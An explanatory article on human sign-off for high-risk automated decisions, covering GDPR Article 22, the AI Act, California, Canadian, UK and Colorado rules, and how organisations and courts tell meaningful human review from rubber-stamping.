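# Human sign-off on high-risk automated decisions, and how to keep it from becoming a rubber stamp

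## What is a human sign-off requirement?

A human sign-off requirement is a rule that an automated decision may not take effect until an authorised person has approved it. Governments, employers and software companies impose this requirement where a computer system proposes something that could do harm if it were wrong, such as stopping a welfare payment or prescribing a drug. The requirement can apply whether the system uses machine learning or a few fixed rules.

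A hypothetical example shows the parts of the rule. A benefits office uses a system that compares claims with payroll records and proposes suspending 400 payments each day. Twenty of these proposals (5%) are wrong because the claimant is entitled to the money. Four reviewers check the proposals before the office pays out. Each has six working hours a day, so together they have 1,440 minutes, or 3.6 minutes per case.

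Each proposed decision specifies a claimant, a payment, a date and a ground for suspension. The reviewer, or approver, has the authority to approve, change or reject it. If she approves, the software records an attestation, a statement under her name that she reviewed this specific decision and approves it. The office may act on the attestation only during its validity period, after which it needs a new one. For example, she might approve on Monday a suspension due on Friday, and on Wednesday the claimant sends in a payslip that explains the discrepancy. A one-day validity period would send the case back to a reviewer, who may see the payslip, whereas a one-week period would let the suspension go ahead based on the information available on Monday.

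The remaining part is when the decision takes effect, and an office can get this wrong without noticing. If the system freezes an account as soon as it flags the claim, the claimant is already without money while the reviewer reads the file. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives a harsher example. Police may arrest people whom a system has picked out and release them only once a human has assessed the case, so the human check comes after the arrest.

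### Approval before effect, and the alternatives

A human sign-off requirement means that an automated system's output has no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. In a February 2020 white paper on artificial intelligence, the European Commission listed this as one of four forms human oversight could take, and gave the refusal of social security benefits as an example. The other three do not require approval before the output takes effect. A person may review the output afterwards, as with a refused credit card application, or watch the system while it runs and stop it if necessary. Designers may also build in limits, such as making a driverless car stop operating in poor visibility.

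These forms of oversight differ in what happens when no one acts. Under a sign-off requirement, a claimant's payments continue until a person approves the suspension. Under live monitoring, the suspension goes ahead unless someone intervenes. Under review on appeal, it stands until the claimant complains, so the person who has just lost the income has to find the error. Under sampling afterwards, it stands unless the case happens to be sampled. The EDPS regards the period before the system's output takes effect as the most consequential stage of oversight, because a person can still prevent the harm.

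The phrase "human in the loop" is too loose for the same reason. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches, and *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide, defines the first as the capability for human intervention in every decision. This is weaker than a duty to approve, because a decision that someone could have stopped but didn't still meets the definition.

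A medical pilot in Utah passes through several of these arrangements in turn. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which follows the company's own account, describes software from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient.
- In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
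- In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

This may be reasonable for acne, which the company calls well understood and low risk. It would be harder to justify at the benefits office. Over a month of 20 working days, a 10% sample would cover 800 of 8,000 suspensions and would probably include about 40 of the 400 wrong ones. Reviewers would catch those 40 only after the claimants had missed a payment. The office would get a decent estimate of its error rate, but the review would do nothing for the other 360 people wrongly suspended.

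### How much one approval covers

A single-use approval covers one exact decision and expires once that decision is carried out. This is the most demanding arrangement, and offices under pressure look for ways around it. One way is batch approval, in which the reviewer ticks 50 cases and signs once. The record then shows 50 approved suspensions, though the reviewer may have only glanced at the list once.

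A standing approval lasts until it expires or someone withdraws it, and covers a whole class of future decisions or a system. A manager at the benefits office might approve in advance every suspension where the death register shows that the claimant has died. The manager has then reviewed the rule, but nobody reviews the individual cases, so a claimant wrongly listed as dead would have their benefits suspended.

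Approval of a whole system is even further removed from the individual claimant. In Utah, the state must approve the pilot in writing before it moves to its next stage. Green (2022) proposes a stricter rule for governments, under which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its planned human oversight works, and win democratic approval before adopting the algorithm.

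System approval and case approval do not replace each other, and Canada's federal government has required both. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the head of a department had to approve a high-impact system before it could operate, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, had to approve a very-high-impact one. At both impact levels, a human still had to make the final decision on each person.

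### What makes a decision high-risk

Sign-off takes time, so rule-makers reserve it for decisions where a mistake matters. The European Commission's white paper proposed two conditions, both of which had to be met: a risky sector, such as healthcare, and a risky use within it. A hospital's appointment scheduling system would not normally qualify. A use could be considered risky if it had legal or similarly significant effects on someone's rights, posed a risk of injury, death or significant damage, or had effects that people could not reasonably avoid. As an exception, uses in recruitment or affecting workers' rights would count as high-risk in any sector.

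Canada's scale puts more weight on whether anyone can undo the decision. It has four levels and covers systems that make administrative decisions, which are those that affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The levels range from Level I, where impacts are reversible and brief, to Level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. The 2023 directive required a human to make the final decision at Level III and above, and the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposed revision, kept that threshold.

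Departments determine a system's level using the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Level III begins at 51% of the maximum. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards gets 15% off its risk score, so a raw score of 58% would fall to about 49%. That would put the system in Level II, where no human has to make the final decision. Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. Whether a claimant gets a human decision-maker can therefore depend on questionnaire answers that have little to do with the claimant's case.

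Benefit suspensions are hard to place on any such scale. They clearly have legal effect, and they are only partly reversible, because the office can repay the money but cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

### What sign-off is for

People who call for human sign-off often want it for different reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes many roles that a person may play alongside an algorithm, including correcting errors and bias, keeping the system resilient, justifying its decisions, protecting dignity and being accountable. Three purposes are most directly relevant to sign-off.

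The obvious purpose of a sign-off requirement is to catch errors. If the benefits office's reviewers catch 60% of the 20 wrong suspensions each day, they stop 12 and let 8 through.

Another purpose of sign-off is to make a person responsible for the decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe a wrong they call "agency laundering", in which someone obscures their moral responsibility for an action by using a technology to take it, which keeps others from demanding an account. An office that answers every complaint with "the system did it" is laundering its agency. Putting a reviewer's name on each decision makes that answer harder to give, but senior managers can then avoid responsibility by blaming the reviewer.

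The third is giving the affected person a human decision-maker who can take in an explanation that fits none of the system's categories. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) argue that when a system seems to have a human in the loop but actually runs automatically, the mismatch makes it harder for individuals to make choices about automated systems and for societies to govern them. A claimant who believes a caseworker weighed her file may well not think to ask how the software works.

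A sign-off process can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A second piece of software that caught 18 of the 20 wrong suspensions would find more errors than the reviewers but would not serve the other two purposes. A manager who signs the whole day's list at once accepts responsibility in a form that an auditor could enforce, but catches no errors. A caseworker who telephones every claimant and listens patiently, but has no power to change the outcome, provides human contact but makes no decision. Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should stop carelessly placing a human in the loop and regulate the combined system of human and machine. For sign-off, that means at least deciding which purpose the signature serves, because each purpose calls for a different kind of approver.

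### The rubber stamp

Suppose the four reviewers approve everything. All 20 wrong suspensions then go through, each with a valid attestation. An approval is a rubber stamp when the approver doesn't really consider whether the automated decision is right, and its record can look exactly like the record of a careful review.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for the inclusion of humans as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated system. He was concerned partly because some rules apply only to fully automated decisions, so an organisation can escape them by adding a person who changes nothing. *When is a decision automated?* describes government officials using a similar defence. They answer concerns about fundamental rights by saying that the tool does not make the final decision, as happened with a British visa algorithm.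 Canada has closed this gap for its own departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover a system that only recommends denying a benefit, even though an officer then makes the decision.

Wagner examined three cases. Drivers of partly self-driving cars need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control, which is too long for most emergencies. Content moderators at Facebook had a few seconds for each item. The border police case is the most instructive because the officers appear to have a real choice. Software analyses passenger records and estimates who is likely to be a criminal, and an officer decides whether to search. But the police also use search results to calibrate the software, so they need officers to follow up its suggestions, even when this leads to searches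 that find nothing. An officer who cannot ignore a suggestion is carrying out the algorithm's decision and is personally liable for it, while the developers are not. Wagner's evidence for the border police case is thin. It rests partly on conversations with people who know the practice, and it shows how quasi-automation could arise more than how often it does.

A better-documented example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. It matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices, which staff were formally responsible for checking. The EDPS recounts that many staff processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. They could in theory override the system. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence, may not fully explain why they didn't review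 the notices properly, because the targets also pushed them to work quickly.

Wagner offers seven signs for telling quasi-automation from real human agency. Suspicion should rise when the operator has:

- little time for the task
- few qualifications for it
- heavy liability if it goes wrong
- little support, psychological or otherwise
- to adapt to the system, instead of the system serving the operator
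- incomplete information
- no real authority to change the decision, or authority that goes unused.

Data-protection regulators had already written a similar but shorter legal test. Most of the signs are sensible, but two need care. One is heavy liability, which is a warning sign only when people have little control. Wagner himself holds that people with more agency should accept more liability.

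The other difficulty is that a reviewer may have authority but rarely need to use it. Wagner treats an operator who very rarely disagrees with the machine as probably lacking agency. At the benefits office, a perfect reviewer would reject 5% of proposals, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and raises no false alarms would reject 3%, and a rubber stamp would reject none. The office could tell these reviewers apart within a week or two. But if the system erred once in a thousand cases, the perfect reviewer would reject 0.1%, about two cases a week across the whole office, and would look much like someone who never opened the files.

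A misleadingly high agreement rate can do more damage when it helps justify ending prior approval. The Utah pilot will stop requiring physicians to approve prescriptions in advance only if it meets safety targets, one of which is 95% agreement between the software and the physicians. Physicians who approved every prescription without checking it would produce 100% agreement. Independent review by two physicians gives some protection, as do the other targets, which include zero serious adverse events. Still, careless approval in the first stage would help the software qualify for the second, in which no physician sees a prescription before the patient does.

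## When does the law require approval before a decision takes effect?

Few laws require a person to approve each automated decision before it takes effect. More often, laws ban decisions made without human involvement, or require only that someone be able to step in. An office can comply with some of these rules without approving decisions in advance. The table compares the main European and North American laws.

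| Rule | Trigger | Before or after effect | Who must act | Time limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Before, to stay outside the ban; after, on request, if an exception applies | Someone acting for the organisation | Normally one month to answer a request | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
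| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Use of a high-risk AI system | During use | Trained person chosen by the organisation using it | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act Article 14(5) (EU) | Action based on a remote biometric identification | Before | At least two competent people | None | As above |
| AI Act Article 26(10) (EU) | Biometric search of recorded material for a suspect | Before or shortly after | Judge or administrative authority | 48 hours to request authorisation | As above, if national law allows fines on public bodies |
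| SB 947 (California) | Employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Before | Human reviewer | None | $500 per violation, plus other remedies |
| Privacy rules (California) | Significant decision without human involvement | Before, to stay outside the rules; after, on appeal | Person able to change the decision | None for the review | Fine per violation |
| SB 1120 (California) | Health insurer denies, delays or changes care as not medically necessary | Before | Licensed clinician | Insurer's normal deadline for deciding | Regulator's penalties |
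| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Federal system at impact Level III or IV | Before | Human decision-maker | None | Internal measures, no fine |

### The EU's ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, described the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

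As an exception, an organisation may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then offer safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. A human therefore gets involved only after the decision, and only if the person asks. For example, a bank relying on the contract exception could refuse a loan without involving staff, and the applicant would have to ask for a person to review the refusal.

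Article 22 does not require human sign-off, but it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a reviewer at the benefits office really decides each suspension, the article does not apply and the office needs no exception. Without reviewers, the office would need a law authorising the automated suspensions.

This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer is ineffective, an incentive that worried Wagner. British legislators have tried to remove that incentive from their own version, Article 22A, which treats a decision as solely automated unless a human is meaningfully involved.

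### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to meet their payment commitments. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

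The CJEU rejected that argument. Had it succeeded, Article 22 would have had little effect on lending, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and any lender with a clerk in the process could have said that its own decision was not solely automated. The court read "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. For the third condition, it relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. Where a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

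The court was trying to close the gap that would exist if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then demand an explanation of the scoring logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. Asking the lender would not help either, because lenders generally don't have that information.

So a final human sign-off does not take an automated score outside the rule if the person signing nearly always follows the score. Even if a bank clerk signed every refusal this way, SCHUFA would still need an exception.

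It is less clear what counts as "strongly". The judgment also refers to a score that plays a "determining role", and it gives no percentage for either phrase. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the court took the facts on this point from the German court's description. The judges did not examine how bank staff read applications or how often the staff should have disagreed with the score.

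That omission matters when applying the ruling elsewhere. Even reviewers who made no mistakes would approve 95% of the benefits office's proposed suspensions, so a high rate of agreement alone doesn't show that reviewers draw strongly on the system's output.

It is also uncertain whether the ruling applies to an organisation that both runs the system and employs the reviewer. The court was concerned about a gap that arose because three parties were involved. Here, a claimant can ask the benefits office about both the software and the suspension. The office would still be unwise to rely on this difference, because the court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on it.

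### The AI Act requires the ability to intervene

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products, with its heaviest demands on those it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as amended in 2026, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

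- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

None of these requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. The benefits office could let its software suspend payments immediately while a trained supervisor watched the suspensions on a screen, with an explanation beside each one, a button to reverse it and another to halt the system. This arrangement could satisfy the whole list without anyone approving the suspensions. It might still break Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies alongside the AI Act.

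Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider might conclude that benefit suspensions are serious enough to need approval in advance, and build the software to require it. But that would be the provider's judgement about one use, and another provider could decide differently.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. Otherwise, deployers may organise their staff as they choose to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies.

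The Act comes closest to requiring sign-off in Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If this rule applied to a shopping centre's camera system, the centre would need both confirmations before removing someone the system had matched to a list of banned visitors.

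The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The Act's strictest approval rule can therefore be set aside in settings where a false match may lead to arrest or detention.

Police who run a biometric search on recorded material to find a particular suspect must request authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They may request it before the search, or afterwards without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. They do not need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

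Officers could therefore start a search on Monday morning and ask for permission on Wednesday morning. The authorisation covers the use of the software, not what the police then do about a match. A separate rule in the Act prohibits them from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision with adverse legal effects.

Article 26 sets a 48-hour deadline for requesting authorisation, but no deadline for the answer and no expiry date for the authorisation. The other rules in the table don't set an expiry date for approvals either, so an organisation that wants one has to set its own.

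### When the AI Act's duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act shortly before that date. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for
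- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* includes employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services in the first group. The benefits office's software would probably belong there too. The Forum attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and guidance.

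A system already in use when the rules start to apply will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer that starts using software in November 2027 to recommend dismissals, and leaves the design alone, could therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely. The benefits office would have until August 2030.

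Once the duties apply, providers or deployers that breach them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, an online copy of the relevant article.

The amendments also weakened a training duty that was already in force. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to support the development of that literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 will still require competence and training for the people who oversee high-risk systems, but this requirement may not apply to the benefits office's reviewers until 2030.

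### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California has gone further for one kind of decision with SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It is one of four laws on workplace AI reported in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers public and private employers.

According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not base the decision on output that it can't corroborate or that the reviewer concludes is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

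The law's provisions together require a human to review the decision before it takes effect, though the law does not state this outright. An employer may not base a dismissal on an output it cannot corroborate. When it tells the employee about the decision, it must also give written notice that a human has reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. An employer that dismissed someone on Monday but did not check the output until Thursday could not truthfully give that notice on Monday.

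The enacted version of the bill requires less checking than the June 2026 version, which required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026). Under the enacted version, the reviewer only has to corroborate the decision, and may do so with the data that the system itself collected or used.

The committee's analysis describes a company that put AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans. The system wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. Suppose a similar system recommends disciplining a driver for 12 dangerous incidents in a month. An investigator who watched the footage or asked the driver would learn that other cars had cut the driver off. A manager who only opened the system's log would find the same 12 incidents and could claim to have corroborated the recommendation.

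Lawyers advising employers have described a stricter duty than the text contains. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The law says only that supporting information "may include" these sources, and it allows the system's own data to be used instead of all of them. A court might still decide that corroboration requires more than comparing an output with its own input, since the word normally implies support from another source. But the drafting gives employers a good argument against that reading, and the legislature strengthened that argument when it dropped the independent investigation.

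Legislators narrowed the bill in other ways. The June version covered independent contractors as well as employees, and applied to "deactivation", the gig platforms' term for cutting off a worker's account. The duties in the final version refer to employees, discipline and termination. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier drafts also let workers sue for damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final version, but the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) confirms that workers have no right to sue under it. Newsom had vetoed a broader predecessor, SB 7.

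The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed 100 people without corroboration would owe $50,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, which a large company could easily afford. Other remedies may be a stronger deterrent, including punitive damages and, according to CDF Labor Law, reinstatement. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

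The rule on proof may affect daily practice more. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. An employer with no record of what its reviewer looked at would find it difficult to show that it complied. It would probably claim instead that it did not rely primarily on the system, and argue about the meaning of "primarily", which the law does not define.

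### California's privacy rules

An employer that complies with SB 947 may also have to comply with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027. These regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The bill text published by GovBuddy expressly preserves them for businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act.

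The privacy regulations work much like Article 22 of the GDPR. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people before using the technology and generally let them opt out. In many cases, it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision instead of the opt-out.

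The two California rules can apply differently to the same review. If a manager carefully reviews every dismissal that a system proposes, her involvement may take the employer outside the privacy regulations. But SB 947 would still apply if the employer relied primarily on the system, so the manager would have to corroborate each output and the employer would have to send the notice.

### Decisions that only a person may make

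The clearest sign-off requirements reserve a decision for a human. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, does this for health insurance. Only a physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Insurers may use software to help with the review, but not to make that decision.

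Other states followed in 2025. Texas barred the reviewers who assess claims for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

California's rule deliberately lets an insurer's software approve treatment without a clinician, so that clinicians spend their time on cases in which a patient could lose something. If an insurer received 10,000 requests a day and its software proposed denying 800 of them, clinicians would have to review those 800. The insurer would bear most of the cost of a wrong approval, and it could absorb that loss more easily than a patient could bear a wrong denial. Likewise, nobody at the benefits office has to sign for a payment to continue.

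Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels. Unlike the GDPR's ban, this rule depends on how the decision affects the person, so a department can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. However, the directive is an internal government policy, so it binds federal departments but not provinces, banks or private employers.

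## What separates a meaningful review from a rubber stamp?

A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. Regulators developed this idea to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token reviewer. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data-protection authorities wrote that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

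Britain has since put the idea into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful", so the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's privacy regulator, has proposed a test. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), guidance that the regulator updated on 31 March 2026 and that was still a draft in July, lists five criteria. The reviewer should:

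- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO does not present the list as complete, and it notably omits time. Under Colorado's new rules, an employer can cite time, among other things, as evidence that a manager's review was real.

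### One wrong suspension and six ways to miss it

The British and Colorado lists together contain six conditions: timing, authority, competence, information, time and actual consideration. One example shows why each is needed. Suppose an employer's payroll system fails in February, so the employer pays a worker two months' wages in March. The worker also receives a benefit, and the benefits office's software records twice her usual income and proposes suspending her payments. She has already sent in payslips that explain the double payment, so the reviewer should reject the proposal.

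The ICO says that a person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while someone can still change it. If software stops a payment at midnight and the reviewer opens the file at nine, she is too late to prevent a mistake.

A reviewer without authority may spot an error in time and still be unable to stop it. A "reject" button is of little use to her if a team leader has to confirm each rejection and routinely refuses.

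Competence matters because a reviewer who doesn't know how the software uses the payroll data can misread them. The data show when an employer paid the wages, not when the employee earned them. A reviewer who doesn't know this may see that the March figure really is double and approve the suspension.

She may know all this but not have the payslips. If the screen shows only "income mismatch, 94% confidence", she can't check whether the flag is right. Or the payslips may be in the file as scans that take six minutes to find and read, when the office's staffing allows 3.6 minutes per case. She could spend longer on this case only by taking time from the others.

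Finally, the reviewer has to consider the case. She could have the authority, the training, the payslips and half an hour, and still press "approve" without reading anything. Managers can meet the other conditions through staffing, training and software, but this one is up to her, and it is the hardest for an outsider to check.

### Every decision needs its own review

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply its criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no meaningful human involvement. If the benefits office carefully reviewed 40 of its 400 daily proposals and let the rest through, the other 360 would still be solely automated decisions.

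People who work on the system at other stages do not count as reviewers. Designers make their choices before anyone applies the system to a particular person, so they can't change that person's outcome. A clerk who only enters the data doesn't count either.

One of the ICO's examples sets a fairly low bar for meaningful involvement. An employer's clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful, but a manager who looks only at the clocking-in data would not learn that the clock was wrong, or that the employee had agreed a later start with her supervisor. The criterion on information refers to the data and factors behind the decision, so a reviewer could satisfy it without looking for anything the system had missed. California's SB 947 has a similar weakness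 because it lets an employer corroborate a dismissal with the system's own data.

In Britain, an organisation that does not want to review every case may generally automate a significant decision if it provides safeguards for the people affected. If the decision relies on sensitive information such as health records, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or authorises it. A benefits office that used medical records would probably need such a law.

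A token reviewer is less useful to an employer under this option than under a ban, because the employer can admit that its software rejects people and offer them the safeguards. But the employer still has a reason to claim that a human decides, since it then doesn't have to provide the safeguards.

### Real review for green candidates, a rubber stamp for red ones

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that when the regulator looked at automated recruitment, most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand. But the evidence indicated that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

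In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. She studies the green candidates and may review some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she rubber-stamped those rejections, which are therefore solely automated decisions.

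The same manager, with the same training, authority and screen, carries out a real review for one candidate and a token one for another. Whether the review is meaningful therefore depends on the candidate, so an auditor who asked only whether the employer's process included meaningful review would be asking too broad a question.

The manager also gives her attention to the candidates who need it least. An unsuitable green candidate will probably fail the interview, but nobody will discover that a red candidate was suitable, because red candidates never get an interview. The manager has good reason to work this way, since her employer pays for a bad hire, while a wrong rejection mostly harms the candidate. California's health insurance rule directs attention to rejections instead, by letting software approve treatment but requiring a clinician for each denial.

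By contrast, the ICO counts it as meaningful involvement when a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, weighs them against other material such as CVs, and then decides on each person. Employers must either review every candidate this way or provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

It is unclear how common the red and green pattern is. The ICO says it "frequently" saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review lower-scoring candidates' scores or answers, but gives no figure. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely, without even a nominal human reviewer.

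### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a group of cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, it had to decide whether humans had meaningfully reviewed Uber's decisions to close the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. Uber's software had detected signs of fraud, but the company said that people made the decisions. It said that members of a risk team in Kraków investigated the signals, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account.

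A lower court accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal court did not. It held that Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than purely symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and nobody on the team had spoken to the drivers before deciding.

The ruling shows that a second signature is little proof of a meaningful review. Two people who see the same fraud signals and know nothing else about the driver are likely to make the same mistake. A conversation with the driver could have given the reviewers new information, such as an innocent reason for an odd route.

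The court found that Uber had failed to prove that the Kraków staff's role was substantial, even though Uber had the evidence that could have settled the matter. It did not find that the staff never read the files. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how its software produced drivers' fraud probability scores and earnings profiles.

In March 2025, the Dutch data-protection authority opened a consultation on guidance about meaningful human intervention, which it said must be more than symbolic. It considered both the reviewer and her working conditions, including time pressure and how clearly the software presents its results. By that standard, an organisation with a well-trained, conscientious reviewer could still fail if it gave her a confusing screen and more cases than she could review in time.

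### Colorado presumes that a score mattered

Colorado's law SB 26-189 applies to technology that "materially influences" certain important decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, lists decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, essential government services and public benefits. From 1 January 2027, an organisation that uses such technology must notify people, explain adverse outcomes and let those affected request a human review.

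Almost everything depends on whether the technology influenced the decision, and an organisation with a human reviewer would naturally say that it did not. The state's attorney general adopted rules on this point on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), from a recruiting-industry newsletter, quotes the main provisions. If an organisation reviews a system's rank, score, classification or recommendation about someone before or during its decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision.

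The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. It can show that this person:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct her own review
- had the subject expertise for it.

It can also point to evidence that it made a decision that went against the output.

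In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

In a harder case between these two, software ranks 80 applicants and the manager interviews only the top five, taking detailed notes. The notes are good evidence that someone reviewed those five, but not that anyone considered the applicant in sixth place, whose work samples nobody opened. She is the person most likely to complain, and to rebut the presumption for her, the employer would need a record of someone considering her application.

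Colorado looks for broader information than in the ICO's lateness example, because the reviewer must examine something other than the output, but this doesn't clearly require evidence from outside the system. A manager who read the same work samples the software had scored would be examining something other than its score. She could catch errors in how it had judged the samples, but would not find out that one belonged to a different candidate.

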